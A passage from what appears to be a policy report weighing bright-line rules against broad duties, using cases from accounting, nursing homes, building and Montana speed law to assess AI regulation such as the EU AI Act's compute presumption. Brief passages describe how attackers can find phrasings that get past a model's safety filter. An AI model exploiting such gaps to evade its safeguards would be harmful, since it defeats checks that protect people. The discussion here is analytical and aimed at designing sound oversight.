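American regulators drew a different lesson and began to limit supervisors' discretion. In 2025 the Federal Reserve and other agencies told examiners to stop considering reputational risk, the danger that bad publicity would hurt a bank. Critics had complained that examiners used this vague idea to push banks into dropping lawful but unpopular customers. In October the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to define an "unsafe or unsound" practice mainly by its likely material harm to a bank's finances. They also proposed restricting the formal warnings examiners can issue. In November the Fed told its supervisors to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and documents.

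Silicon Valley Bank's failure provides some evidence that findings about processes can draw attention away from financial risks. Supervisors had 31 open findings at the bank, many of them about processes, and a shorter list might have directed more attention to its bonds and uninsured deposits. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has argued that examiners became distracted from such basic risks.

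But the limits could slow supervision further. The Fed's review had already found that examiners spent too long collecting evidence. Poor governance and unrealistic models often show up before losses do, and an examiner who must first demonstrate material financial harm may be left with little time to prevent it.

A similar limit would hinder AI regulators more. A bank examiner can at least estimate what a rise in interest rates would do to a bond portfolio, but an official who finds that a developer's test machines can reach the internet cannot reliably estimate the harm a future model might do through that connection. If the law allowed the official to object only after showing that material harm was likely, the developer could leave the connection open.

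## Comparisons in accounting, nursing homes, building and driving

In bank supervision, it is hard to separate the effect of a duty's wording from the effect of how well officials enforced it. Some research in other fields isolates the effect of wording better. Accounting researchers asked finance executives to make a reporting decision under either a precise or a vague standard, and Australian researchers compared two independent inspections of the same nursing homes. The evidence from building and driving is less controlled, but it shows what happened when a whole country or state relied on a broad duty.

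### Enron's 3% and Lehman's 105%

In the 1990s, American accounting had a bright-line rule for entities that companies set up to hold assets and debts. A company could usually leave such an entity off its balance sheet if outsiders controlled the entity and supplied equity worth at least 3% of its assets. An entity with $100 million of assets could borrow $97 million and raise $3 million in equity from an outsider, without any of the debt appearing on the company's balance sheet. Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, used many entities of this kind.

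One of them, Chewco, bought an investor's share of an Enron joint venture in 1997 for $383 million, so it needed about $11.5 million of outside equity. Barclays supplied nearly all of this as loans made to look like equity, and the joint venture put up $6.6 million in cash as security for them. The secured part of the money was never at risk, so Chewco fell short of 3%. When the shortfall was discovered in 2001, Enron had to restate its accounts to include Chewco and the joint venture, which added between $561 million and $711 million to its reported debt for each year from 1997 to 2000.

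The 3% threshold gave Enron a low target, and an outsider with so little at stake has little reason to watch what the entity does. But the threshold also made the violation easy to prove. Investigators only had to show that some of the equity was missing, whereas Enron's lawyers could have argued for years about whether Chewco was "genuinely independent". Because Chewco failed the test, the case reflects poor auditing as much as it reflects the rule.

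Repo 105, used by Lehman Brothers before the investment bank collapsed in September 2008, is a better example of a transaction designed to fit a bright-line rule. Banks often raise cash through a "repo", in which they hand over securities and agree to buy them back a few days later. Accountants normally treat this as a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet. Knowledge at Wharton traces Repo 105 to an accounting standard, FAS 140, which treated a transfer as a sale if it met certain conditions. One was that the seller no longer had effective control of the assets. An internal Lehman presentation matched each condition to a feature of the deal. To meet the control condition, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash, more than lenders normally required. The reasoning was that $100 would not be enough to buy replacements if the other party failed to return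 the bonds, so Lehman no longer controlled them.

Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts just before it reported its results. A bank with assets of 150 and equity of 10 has a leverage of 15. If it "sells" 20 of bonds and repays 20 of debt, it can report a leverage of 13. A few days later it borrows the money again and takes the bonds back, as Lehman did on an enormous scale.

| End of quarter | Assets removed | Net leverage as reported | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
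|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor generally regarded a change of 0.1 in this ratio as material. Repo 105 also cost more than an ordinary repo, which Lehman could have arranged with largely the same lenders, so the bank was paying extra for the accounting result. Lehman could not find an American law firm to confirm that the deals were true sales, so it obtained an opinion under English law and moved securities from its American businesses to London to use it.

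The line made these deals possible but does not fully explain them. By late 2007, Lehman's staff believed that none of the bank's rivals still used similar deals, although the rivals followed the same accounting standard. Lehman had started in about 2001 and expanded the practice when investors began demanding lower leverage. FAS 140 was also not a pure bright-line rule, because "effective control" is a fairly broad idea. Lehman turned it into a number using the standard's guidance on how much collateral was typical.

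The court-appointed examiner, Anton Valukas, found that Lehman used Repo 105 deals to report much lower leverage than it had, according to passages reproduced by Institutional Investor. Valukas did not have to decide whether the deals complied with the accounting standard FAS 140, because companies also have a general duty not to mislead investors, and Lehman could have breached that duty either way. The broad duty covered conduct that the narrower test may have allowed, but it was applied only after the bank had failed.

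### How executives and auditors respond to precision

Enron and Lehman are famous because they collapsed, so their cases cannot show how often companies exploit precise rules or whether companies would behave better under vague ones. In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) tested whether vague rules lead to better behavior, using two experiments in which chief financial officers decided how to report a lease.

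A company that leases an aircraft for most of its useful life is in much the same position as one that borrows money to buy it. One American test at the time required the company to record a debt if the lease covered at least 75% of the asset's life. The international standard set the threshold at "the major part" of that life. A lease covering 74% could therefore stay off the balance sheet under the American test, but under the international standard an executive would have to explain why 74% was not the major part.

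The executives were less likely to report aggressively (in a way that flattered the company) when the standard was less precise, and they agreed with one another more. Agoglia and colleagues then varied the strength of the company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts. A strong committee made executives less aggressive under the precise standard but had no detectable effect under the less precise one. This result fits poorly with the view that vague duties work only when somebody checks them closely.

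However, the executives probably still expected someone to check their decisions. American companies face regulators and shareholder lawsuits, and an executive who cannot cite a precise rule has to worry about defending the decision later. The vague standard might have restrained them less in a country where nobody sued. The decisions were also hypothetical, so no executive stood to lose a bonus. The result probably also depends on the example researchers choose. A precise rule looks bad when a lease falls just below the threshold, but if the lease covered 80% of the asset's life, the rule would leave no room for aggressive reporting, while "the major part" might leave some.

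Evidence from real audits is more mixed. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, asked 253 auditors at one large firm to describe cases in which they believed a client was trying to manipulate its reported earnings, and collected 515. Where the accounting standard was precise, managers tended to design a transaction around it, as Lehman did. Where it was imprecise, they tended to leave the transaction alone and make a convenient judgment about it. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction in both situations.

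Manipulation therefore continued under imprecise standards, but in a different form. The auditors required changes in only 44% of the cases, and they let others go partly because they lacked convincing evidence that the client was wrong. Nelson and the other researchers also found that auditors corrected small clients more readily than large ones, which suggests that commercial pressure affected their judgment.

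The survey may understate manipulation under imprecise standards, because auditors can describe only the attempts they noticed, and favourable judgments are harder to spot than transactions structured to satisfy a bright-line rule.

A more recent study, *Principles versus rules based standards* (2024), found that the quality of American companies' accounts improved significantly after they adopted ASC 606, a more principles-based standard for deciding when to record revenue. This supports the experiments, but most companies adopted the standard at around the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from those of other changes in the economy. ASC 606 also replaced many separate rules for different industries, so some of the improvement could have come from having one consistent method.

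### Thirty-one standards against more than 500

In 1987 Australia began inspecting nursing homes against 31 broad standards, such as respecting residents' dignity and providing a "homelike environment". By 1986 American inspectors had to check over 500 federal standards, and state requirements often brought the total above a thousand. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) compared the consistency of inspections under the two systems. They had expected the Australian standards to be hopelessly unreliable, and admit they were embarrassed to show them to American regulators.

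To measure reliability, the researchers had each of 50 nursing homes in New South Wales and Victoria inspected by two sides at the same time. One was the usual government team of two or three people, and the other was an experienced independent inspector. The two sides did not discuss their findings until each had rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". On the homelike environment, they gave identical ratings in 88% of homes, rising to 94% after they compared notes. When the researchers combined each home's ratings into a total score, the reliability coefficient was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect.

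The 88% agreement was far better than chance. Inspectors can often agree by chance when nearly every home passes, but the homes in this sample met an average of only 18 of the 31 standards. Two inspectors who gave random ratings with that pass rate would agree at most about half the time.

Three American studies produced much lower figures.

| Study | Homes | Time between inspections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
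| Wisconsin, 1982 | 20 | About a month | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 deficiencies |
| New York and Massachusetts, 1985 | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies |
| Tennessee, 1987 | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the regulations the first had cited |

Homes could have fixed some problems between visits, but in Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found more problems than the first. A bigger difficulty is that the American studies measured agreement differently from the Australian research. Suppose two teams check 500 rules and each finds 20 violations, but only five violations are on both lists. The teams agree on 14% of the 35 violations that either team found, but on 94% of the 500 rules. The American figures are calculated like the 14% and the Australian ones like the 94%, so the true gap is smaller than the reported one.

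Another result from Wisconsin avoids some of this problem. Researchers there created a measure of care with just 11 criteria, and teams using it achieved a reliability coefficient of 0.78. Scores on this measure correlated at only 0.12 with the number of violations government inspectors cited under the full rulebook. Professionals in the state could apparently agree about the quality of care, but the official list did not reflect what they agreed on.

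Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 103 inspections in the two countries to find out why. Nobody could keep a thousand rules in mind, so American inspectors cited a familiar few, which varied with their profession. Once a team had agreed on the problems it had noticed, its leader marked all the other rules as met, often without reading them. In one home, the food problems were too serious for the team to investigate in the time it had. It wanted a dietician to return later, so it rated every dietary standard as met. Inspectors could also choose which of several rules to apply to a problem, with different consequences, so adding rules gave them more discretion, contrary to what legislators intended.

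Specific measures also encouraged homes to perform for inspectors. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. Australian inspectors instead asked residents about their lives and had to discuss the evidence for every standard with the home's managers.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of vague wording, because Australia also had far fewer requirements, smaller homes and a process built around discussion, and 93% of its directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. Inspectors might have applied 31 bright-line rules just as consistently. Braithwaite and Braithwaite also suspect that inspectors in different Australian states applied the standards differently, and they accept that their conclusion about the two countries "may simply not be true", given the small samples.

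Inspectors can also agree with one another and be wrong. American inspectors systematically checked how staff gave out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. Ordinary Australian inspections missed such problems, and Australian inspectors also overlooked some badly treated bedsores. Two assessors of an AI developer could similarly agree that its precautions look adequate because neither has tested them. The study supports having a short list of duties that assessors discuss properly, but it contains no evidence that Australian residents were safer.

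### New Zealand's leaking homes

New Zealand's building reforms of the early 1990s relied on the same kind of outcome-based duty, with worse results. The Building Act 1991 and the code that followed set out what a building had to achieve and mostly left the method to the builder. Roofs and outside walls, for example, had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. A builder could follow a published method that counted as compliance, or persuade the local council that a different one would work. Owners could use a private certifier instead of the council.

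Builders then put up large numbers of homes with complicated roofs, narrow eaves or none, and smooth cladding fixed directly to a timber frame. Water got in around windows and joints and could not drain away, so the frames rotted. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a plausible range of 22,000 to 89,000, and put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

A wall that lets in enough water to rot its frame plainly breaches the duty, so the wording was not obviously at fault. But officials had to approve designs years before anyone could see whether they leaked, and they often accepted weak evidence that a new type of wall would work. Private certifiers competed for business, which gave them a reason to be lenient. By the time rot appeared, builders had repeated the same mistake in thousands of homes, and some of the companies responsible no longer existed.

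Other causes make it hard to blame the performance-based code alone. In the 1990s the approved methods began to allow wall frames made of untreated pine, which rots much faster than treated pine when wet. This mistake was in a detailed technical specification, the most rule-like part of the system. Thousands of Vancouver apartments with similar walls, built in the same period under a more prescriptive code, also leaked. Evidently, either type of regulation could fail when builders used fashionable designs and unfamiliar materials.

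New Zealand kept its performance-based code but tightened the checking. A new Building Act in 2004 introduced licences for builders and stricter requirements for the bodies that approve their work. Officials also wrote a much more detailed method for keeping walls dry. It assigns risk points for features such as wind exposure, height and narrow eaves, and riskier walls need a drained gap behind the cladding. Regulators could write that rule because thousands of walls had already rotted and they could learn from them.

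### Montana's "reasonable and proper" speed

Montana came closest to testing the textbook choice between "65 miles per hour" and "drive prudently". After Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995, the state had no numerical daytime limit for cars on most rural roads. Drivers instead had to obey a 1955 law that required a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper" given the traffic, the brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road and the view ahead (Montana Code Annotated, *61-8-303. Speed restrictions*, 1997).

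In March 1996, a Montana patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's sports car for about eight miles at 85 mph. The road was dry and nearly empty, but narrow and hilly, with no shoulders. The officer considered the speed unsafe and ticketed him. Two juries convicted Stanko, and the case reached the Montana Supreme Court as *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). The judges asked the Attorney General what speed would have been legal there. He could not give a number and said it would depend on the conditions and ultimately on an officer's discretion. About 190 officers patrolled the roads, and they had no guidelines on when a speed became illegal.

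The court struck down the speed provision by four votes to three. It held that drivers could not know in advance what was forbidden, and that the law listed several factors without saying how to weigh them. Drivers could still be punished for reckless or careless driving, but not for their speed alone. Even the judges disagreed about what the law prohibited. On the same evidence, the majority thought it did not clearly prohibit Stanko's driving, while two dissenters thought it clearly did. The Chief Justice, also dissenting, pointed out that drivers had apparently understood the law for 43 years, although for about half of that time they also had a national limit to follow.

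An AI law could probably be vaguer than Montana's and still be upheld. Stanko faced a criminal charge, and American courts usually require less precision in laws that impose civil penalties on businesses, because businesses can take legal advice and ask the regulator what it expects. A developer would still have a good argument that the law was too vague if it had asked which tests were adequate and the regulator had answered only that it depended.

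It is much less clear whether the standard made Montana's roads more dangerous. Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn* reports that 265 people died on them in 1997, the most since the early 1980s, and that support for fixed limits grew as a result. But federal crash records show only 200 deaths in 1996, when the same standard was in force all year, and 269 in 2002, three years after fixed limits returned. The form of the law cannot explain the rise of about a third from 1996 to 1997, because it was the same in both years.

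Campaigners against speed limits have drawn the opposite conclusion from equally thin evidence. *Montana No Speed Limit Safety Paradox* (2010) claims that fatal accidents fell to a record low in the five months between the court's decision and the return of fixed limits in May 1999. Those months were mostly winter and spring, and accident counts over five months in a state with a small population vary a lot by chance. The unreasonable-speed offence also no longer applied by then, so even a real improvement would not show that the standard worked.

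A useful study would compare the daytime death rate per mile driven on the roads that lost their limits with the rate at night, when numerical limits still applied, and with the rate on similar roads in neighbouring states. It would also have to account for visitors. A state traffic official told Deseret News that the law had been "like an invitation" to people who wanted to see how fast their vehicles could go. If the law attracted reckless drivers from elsewhere, Montana's experience would overstate the danger of adopting the same standard everywhere.

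### Oversight, feedback and agreement

Three conditions help explain why broad duties worked better in some of these cases than in others: how good the oversight was, how quickly people learned of mistakes, and how much they agreed on good practice. The classification is rough, and a few cases chosen with hindsight cannot prove that these are the right conditions.

| Case | Oversight | Feedback | Agreement on good practice |
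|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman's Repo 105 | Weak | Slow, because the deals hid the problem | Fairly strong on what a loan is |
| Australian nursing homes | Good for visible problems | Fast, from residents and repeat visits | Strong |
| New Zealand homes | Weak | Slow, because rot took years to appear | Weak for new types of wall |
| Montana speeds | Many officers, no common guidance | Fast for crashes, slow for the law's effect | Weak on the right speed |

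Broad standards did best in the Australian homes, where all three conditions were at least partly present, and worst in New Zealand, where none was. Precise tests also fail under weak oversight, as they did at Lehman. Chicago Booth's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting* describes an economic model of auditing by Gao, Sapra and Xue with a related result. In that model, a principles-based standard works best when the evidence about a company's accounts is strong, but precise rules do more to prevent manipulation by managers when the evidence is weak.

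Frontier AI does not yet have reliable oversight, because the EU's AI safety unit is small and California does not ask officials to approve developers' precautions. Third-party evaluators working inside the companies could improve oversight if they are free to report what they find.

Some dangers meet the other two conditions better than others. Containing models during tests meets both fairly well. When a model enters another company's systems, the victim can complain and engineers can examine a record of what happened. Engineers also already know how to isolate dangerous software. Even under a broad duty, different officials would probably reach similar conclusions.

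Feedback on safeguards against AI help with biological weapons is much worse, because laboratory trials are slow and nobody wants to wait for an attack to learn whether a safeguard was adequate. There is even less agreement on how to measure long-range autonomy. A duty to take "adequate" precautions against these dangers resembles New Zealand's requirement that untried types of wall keep water out, because officials would have to approve the precautions before anyone knew how to tell whether they worked.

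## Designs that combine thresholds with judgment

New Zealand kept its broad duty to build watertight walls but added a detailed method that builders could follow to satisfy it. AI laws can also combine bright lines with judgment in several ways.

### The main combinations

| Design | How it works | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold that triggers a closer look | Crossing a line leads to an examination, and the result decides what the developer must do | Nobody examines a dangerous model below the line |
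| Rebuttable presumption | A fact settles the question unless the developer or regulator shows that this case is different | Well-funded developers contest every case, or nobody does and it becomes an ordinary threshold |
| Broad duty with a safe harbour | A listed practice counts as compliance, but developers may comply in other ways | Developers keep using the practice after it stops working |
| Standard with a hard minimum | Officials may demand more than a fixed amount, but nobody may do less | Developers treat the minimum as the whole duty |
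| Threshold that an agency must update | The law names a number and an agency has to keep it current | The agency acts late, or gives in to lobbying |
| Prohibitions beside flexible duties | The law bans a few acts outright and leaves the rest to judgment | Developers treat anything just outside the ban as permitted |

A safe harbour and a hard minimum can use the same words with opposite effects. If isolating test machines from the internet is a safe harbour, a developer that does it has done enough. If it is a minimum, the developer must isolate the machines and also take any other precautions that a careful company would take. (The leverage ratio is a minimum of this kind for banks.)

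Safe harbours save more expert time, because an official only has to check whether the developer followed the listed practice. But they are dangerous where methods go out of date quickly. If a law accepted one biology test as proof of adequate testing, it would protect a developer that knew the test had become useless. Lawmakers could give each safe harbour an expiry date, or deny it to a developer that knows the practice has failed. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published in August 2026 by the American advocacy group ARI, goes further and proposes that complying with a federal AI law should give developers no safe harbour from liability under other laws.

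Prohibitions work best for conduct that lawmakers can describe without measuring risk. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that from 2 December 2026 the EU would ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. No official has to decide how much of this material is acceptable. A ban on models that help people make biological weapons would be harder to apply, because somebody would have to decide how much help counts.

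### The EU's presumption and designation procedure

The EU's 10^25 threshold is only partly a bright line. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a page of the AI Act's official text, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model meets this standard.

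The European Commission's *Article 52* and guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe the procedure:

1. *Estimate.* The developer estimates the model's total training compute before the large pre-training run starts.
2. *Notify.* If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer must tell the Commission within two weeks and explain how it calculated the figure. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep checking during training and afterwards.
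3. *Rebut.* The developer may argue that its model is an exception. It has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results.
4. *Decide.* The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. Before rejecting it, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and hear its reply.
5. *Designate.* The Commission can also classify a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. The duties then start when it informs the developer.
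6. *Reassess.* After six months, the developer of a designated model can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only if it has new reasons.

Two details make the right to rebut harder to abuse. The duties continue while the Commission considers a developer's argument, so a weak argument does not delay them. The developer also cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe. If it could, it might escape the duties by claiming that its filters work, and the AI Office would then have no occasion to check.

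The definition is a weak point because the Commission treats "most advanced" as a standard that rises as the best models improve. A new model might therefore fall outside the category even if it is as capable of causing serious harm as one that qualified last year.

Designation is meant to cover models that the presumption misses. Better Regulation's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* lists the number of parameters, the training data and the amount of compute, followed by the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, so the judgment itself includes another bright-line rule.

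The procedure is well designed on paper but almost untested. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no reliable public report of a designation, a successful rebuttal or the list of classified models that the Commission must publish. (The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, but under a separate law, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.) Some of this may be happening in private. The AI Office does treat some developers as having systemic-risk models, since Mätzler reports that it sent them extra questions in August. The 60-member expert panel had only recently met for the first time when enforcement began, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

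The EU's design also depends on developers reporting honest figures. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers, who point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. A developer that fails to notify the Commission can be fined, and the duties apply from the moment its model met the condition, but neither rule can be enforced until someone discovers that the model met it.

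Even so, a fixed procedure is valuable when a decision depends on judgment. In June 2026, according to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which amounted to licensing without a licensing law. ARI wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for such decisions. The EU's deadlines and right of reply make it harder for the Commission to use its judgment arbitrarily, though they don't make that judgment better informed.

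### Certifying a maximum failure rate

Another design uses judgment only to choose an acceptable failure rate, then relies on measurement. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes that a public authority set in advance a maximum failure rate and the range of conditions in which a system must stay below it. A tester then estimates the system's failure rate and certifies the system if even a cautious estimate is within the limit.

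The paper's example is a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians. The tester starts with photographs that the system classifies correctly and makes many altered copies of each, with glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise. For each copy, the tester records the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rates highest. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can use it to calculate how often a wrong answer would outscore the right one. The tester repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The tester doesn't need access to the system's internal workings.

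The authority can also divide the permitted risk among different conditions. Suppose the limit is one failure per million hours:

| Condition | Share of driving time | Failures per million hours in that condition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| Electronic noise | 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 0.9 |

The system passes, although it would fail if drivers met glare twice as often as the authority had assumed.

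The paper suggests borrowing aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, which is far too strict for this kind of test to verify in practice. If a tester simply counts failures, it takes about 4,600 representative cases without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that a system fails less than once in a thousand cases, and 4.6 billion to show that it fails less than once in a billion. The paper uses a more conservative formula, which would require about 2 × 10^18 photographs to reduce the margin for error to one in a billion. Testing a thousand photographs a second, that would take more than 70 million years. Nobody has certified a real braking system this way, and the paper presents its example as a proof of concept.

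More modest limits are feasible for a system that does one job, in conditions testers can reproduce, and fails in ways everyone recognises. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) notes that governments usually regulate physical systems such as self-driving vehicles by testing and certifying them before use. British law provides for what is effectively a driving test for these vehicles. The paper contrasts them with AI agents, which people can adapt to many tasks.

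Language models are a poor fit for this method because their scores often do not follow a bell curve when testers add typing errors to a text. The statistical guarantee then no longer holds, though the estimates can still be accurate. *Bounding the Black Box* also cites research in which small wording changes made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

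The larger problem is that the method assumes failures happen at random and excludes deliberate attacks. Suppose a filter fails on one phrasing in 10,000. An ordinary user may never come across it, but an attacker who tries 10,000 random phrasings has a 63% chance of success, and a competent attacker does not choose at random. A certified failure rate could be useful for an emergency shutdown switch or a data centre's backup power supply, but it could not show that a model is safe from deliberate misuse.

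### One model under three laws

A hypothetical model is trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. It is unremarkable at most tasks but very good at finding unknown flaws in widely used software, which helps both criminals and the engineers who fix the flaws. Its developer plans the training in January, starts in March and releases the model in July. In September, criminals use it to break into hospital computer systems.

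A law that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations does not apply to this model. The developer could add another 3.9 × 10^25 operations without legal consequence. The law costs the developer and the regulator nothing, and the regulator learns about the danger in September.

A duty of reasonable care covers the model from the start, but the developer decides in June which tests and safeguards are reasonable. It might test the model only on old, well-known flaws, or argue that the benefits to defenders outweigh the risk. Unless officials review models before release, nobody with authority examines these choices until a hospital sues. The threat of a lawsuit may still make the developer more careful in June, especially if it can afford to pay the damages.

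Under a rule that combines a presumption at 10^25 operations with a power to designate, the developer must notify the regulator before training starts. Its duties to assess and reduce the risk then apply throughout. The developer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model's general scores are well below the best. This might succeed under the EU's wording, which leaves unclear whether one exceptional ability is enough to put a model among the most advanced. The regulator could then designate the model, but only if it found that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the leading models.

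| | Threshold at 10^26 | Reasonable care | Presumption at 10^25 with designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model covered? | No | Yes | Yes, unless a rebuttal succeeds |
| When does the regulator hear of it? | September | Usually September | By early March |
| Main cost | The harm | The developer's analysis, then litigation | Notices, rebuttals and reviews |
| Room for manoeuvre | Stay below the line | Choose convenient tests | Understate compute, stress average scores, then choose convenient tests |

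The combination does best in this example, mainly because its threshold is lower. A pure threshold of 10^25 would also have covered the model. The power to designate matters more if the developer transfers the same skill to a smaller model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations. No presumption applies to that model, so the regulator has to discover what the model can do. The AI Office now has channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help, but it could still easily not find out until September.

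The combination also saves only a modest amount of expert time, because the regulator still has to review the safety file of every covered model. The invented regulator described earlier receives 30 major releases a year and needs 24 weeks of work to review each file. Suppose 20 models exceed the line, four developers try to rebut the presumption and two succeed, and the regulator designates two smaller models. If a notice takes one week of work, a rebuttal six and a designation 24, deciding who is covered takes 20 + 24 + 48 = 92 weeks. Reviewing the 20 models that end up covered takes another 480. The total of 572 weeks requires 13 people, compared with 16 for reviewing every release.

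A safe harbour would save much more time. If 15 of the 20 developers followed a listed practice that took two weeks to check, the total would fall to 92 + 30 + 120 = 242 weeks, or the work of between five and six people. The regulator could then spend most of its time on unusual models.

### Do combinations inherit both sets of faults?

Critics could object that a law combining a threshold with a vague duty lets developers stay just under the threshold and exploit the vagueness, while adding disputes about where each applies. Whether these problems make the law worse depends on how it combines the two.

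Suppose a compute threshold would catch 70% of dangerous models, and officials who examined a dangerous model would recognise the danger 60% of the time. If officials examine only models above the threshold, the law catches 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of dangerous models, which is fewer than either method would catch alone. If the law instead covers any model that exceeds the threshold or fails an examination, it misses 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of dangerous models and catches 88%.

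The comparison reverses for harmless models. If the threshold covers 20% of them and officials wrongly judge 10% dangerous, the first arrangement burdens 2% of harmless models and the second burdens 28%. The objection is therefore half right, because each arrangement reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Lawmakers can accept the second arrangement if the duty it triggers is light.

These figures assume that the two methods make mistakes independently. That makes the second arrangement look better than it is, because the small, efficient models most likely to fall below a threshold are also the ones officials are least likely to hear about. The first arrangement may do better than 42%, since officials who receive fewer files can examine each one more carefully.

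### Who updates the threshold, and how fast

A power to designate individual models can fill gaps while a threshold is out of date, but a small office cannot use it to replace the threshold, so someone still has to update the number. The European Commission is a better choice for this than California's legislature by the tests that Schuett and colleagues propose, which are expertise and the ability to update the text easily. The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the EU's member governments object within three months, or six if they extend the period.

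The Act requires the Commission to do this "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no deadline. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) relays an MLex report that the Commission had prioritized reviewing the compute threshold that year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. The threshold in the official text was still 10^25 in late July. Postponing the criteria may be the worse decision, since they would help officials judge models that the threshold misses.

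The Act is also unclear about whether the threshold should go up or down. A recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust it, but these can justify changes in opposite directions. Like California, the Commission has to decide whether the threshold should track a particular ability or the newest models before it can choose a number.

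Suppose the Commission wants to catch models with a particular ability that takes 10^25 operations today, and the compute needed falls to a sixth each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate. If drafting and approval take a year, a threshold of 10^25 will be six times too high when it takes effect. If the new threshold then has to last another year, the Commission should set it for the middle of that year, 18 months from now, at 10^25 / 6^1.5, or about 7 × 10^23. It would start about 2.4 times too low and end about 2.4 times too high.

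Lawmakers could instead write a schedule into the law that lowers the threshold each year unless the agency publishes reasons to stop it. The threshold would then keep falling even if the agency were busy or under pressure from companies. But the schedule might be wrong. If it assumed a sixfold improvement each year and the true rate were threefold, the threshold would be eight times too low after three years.
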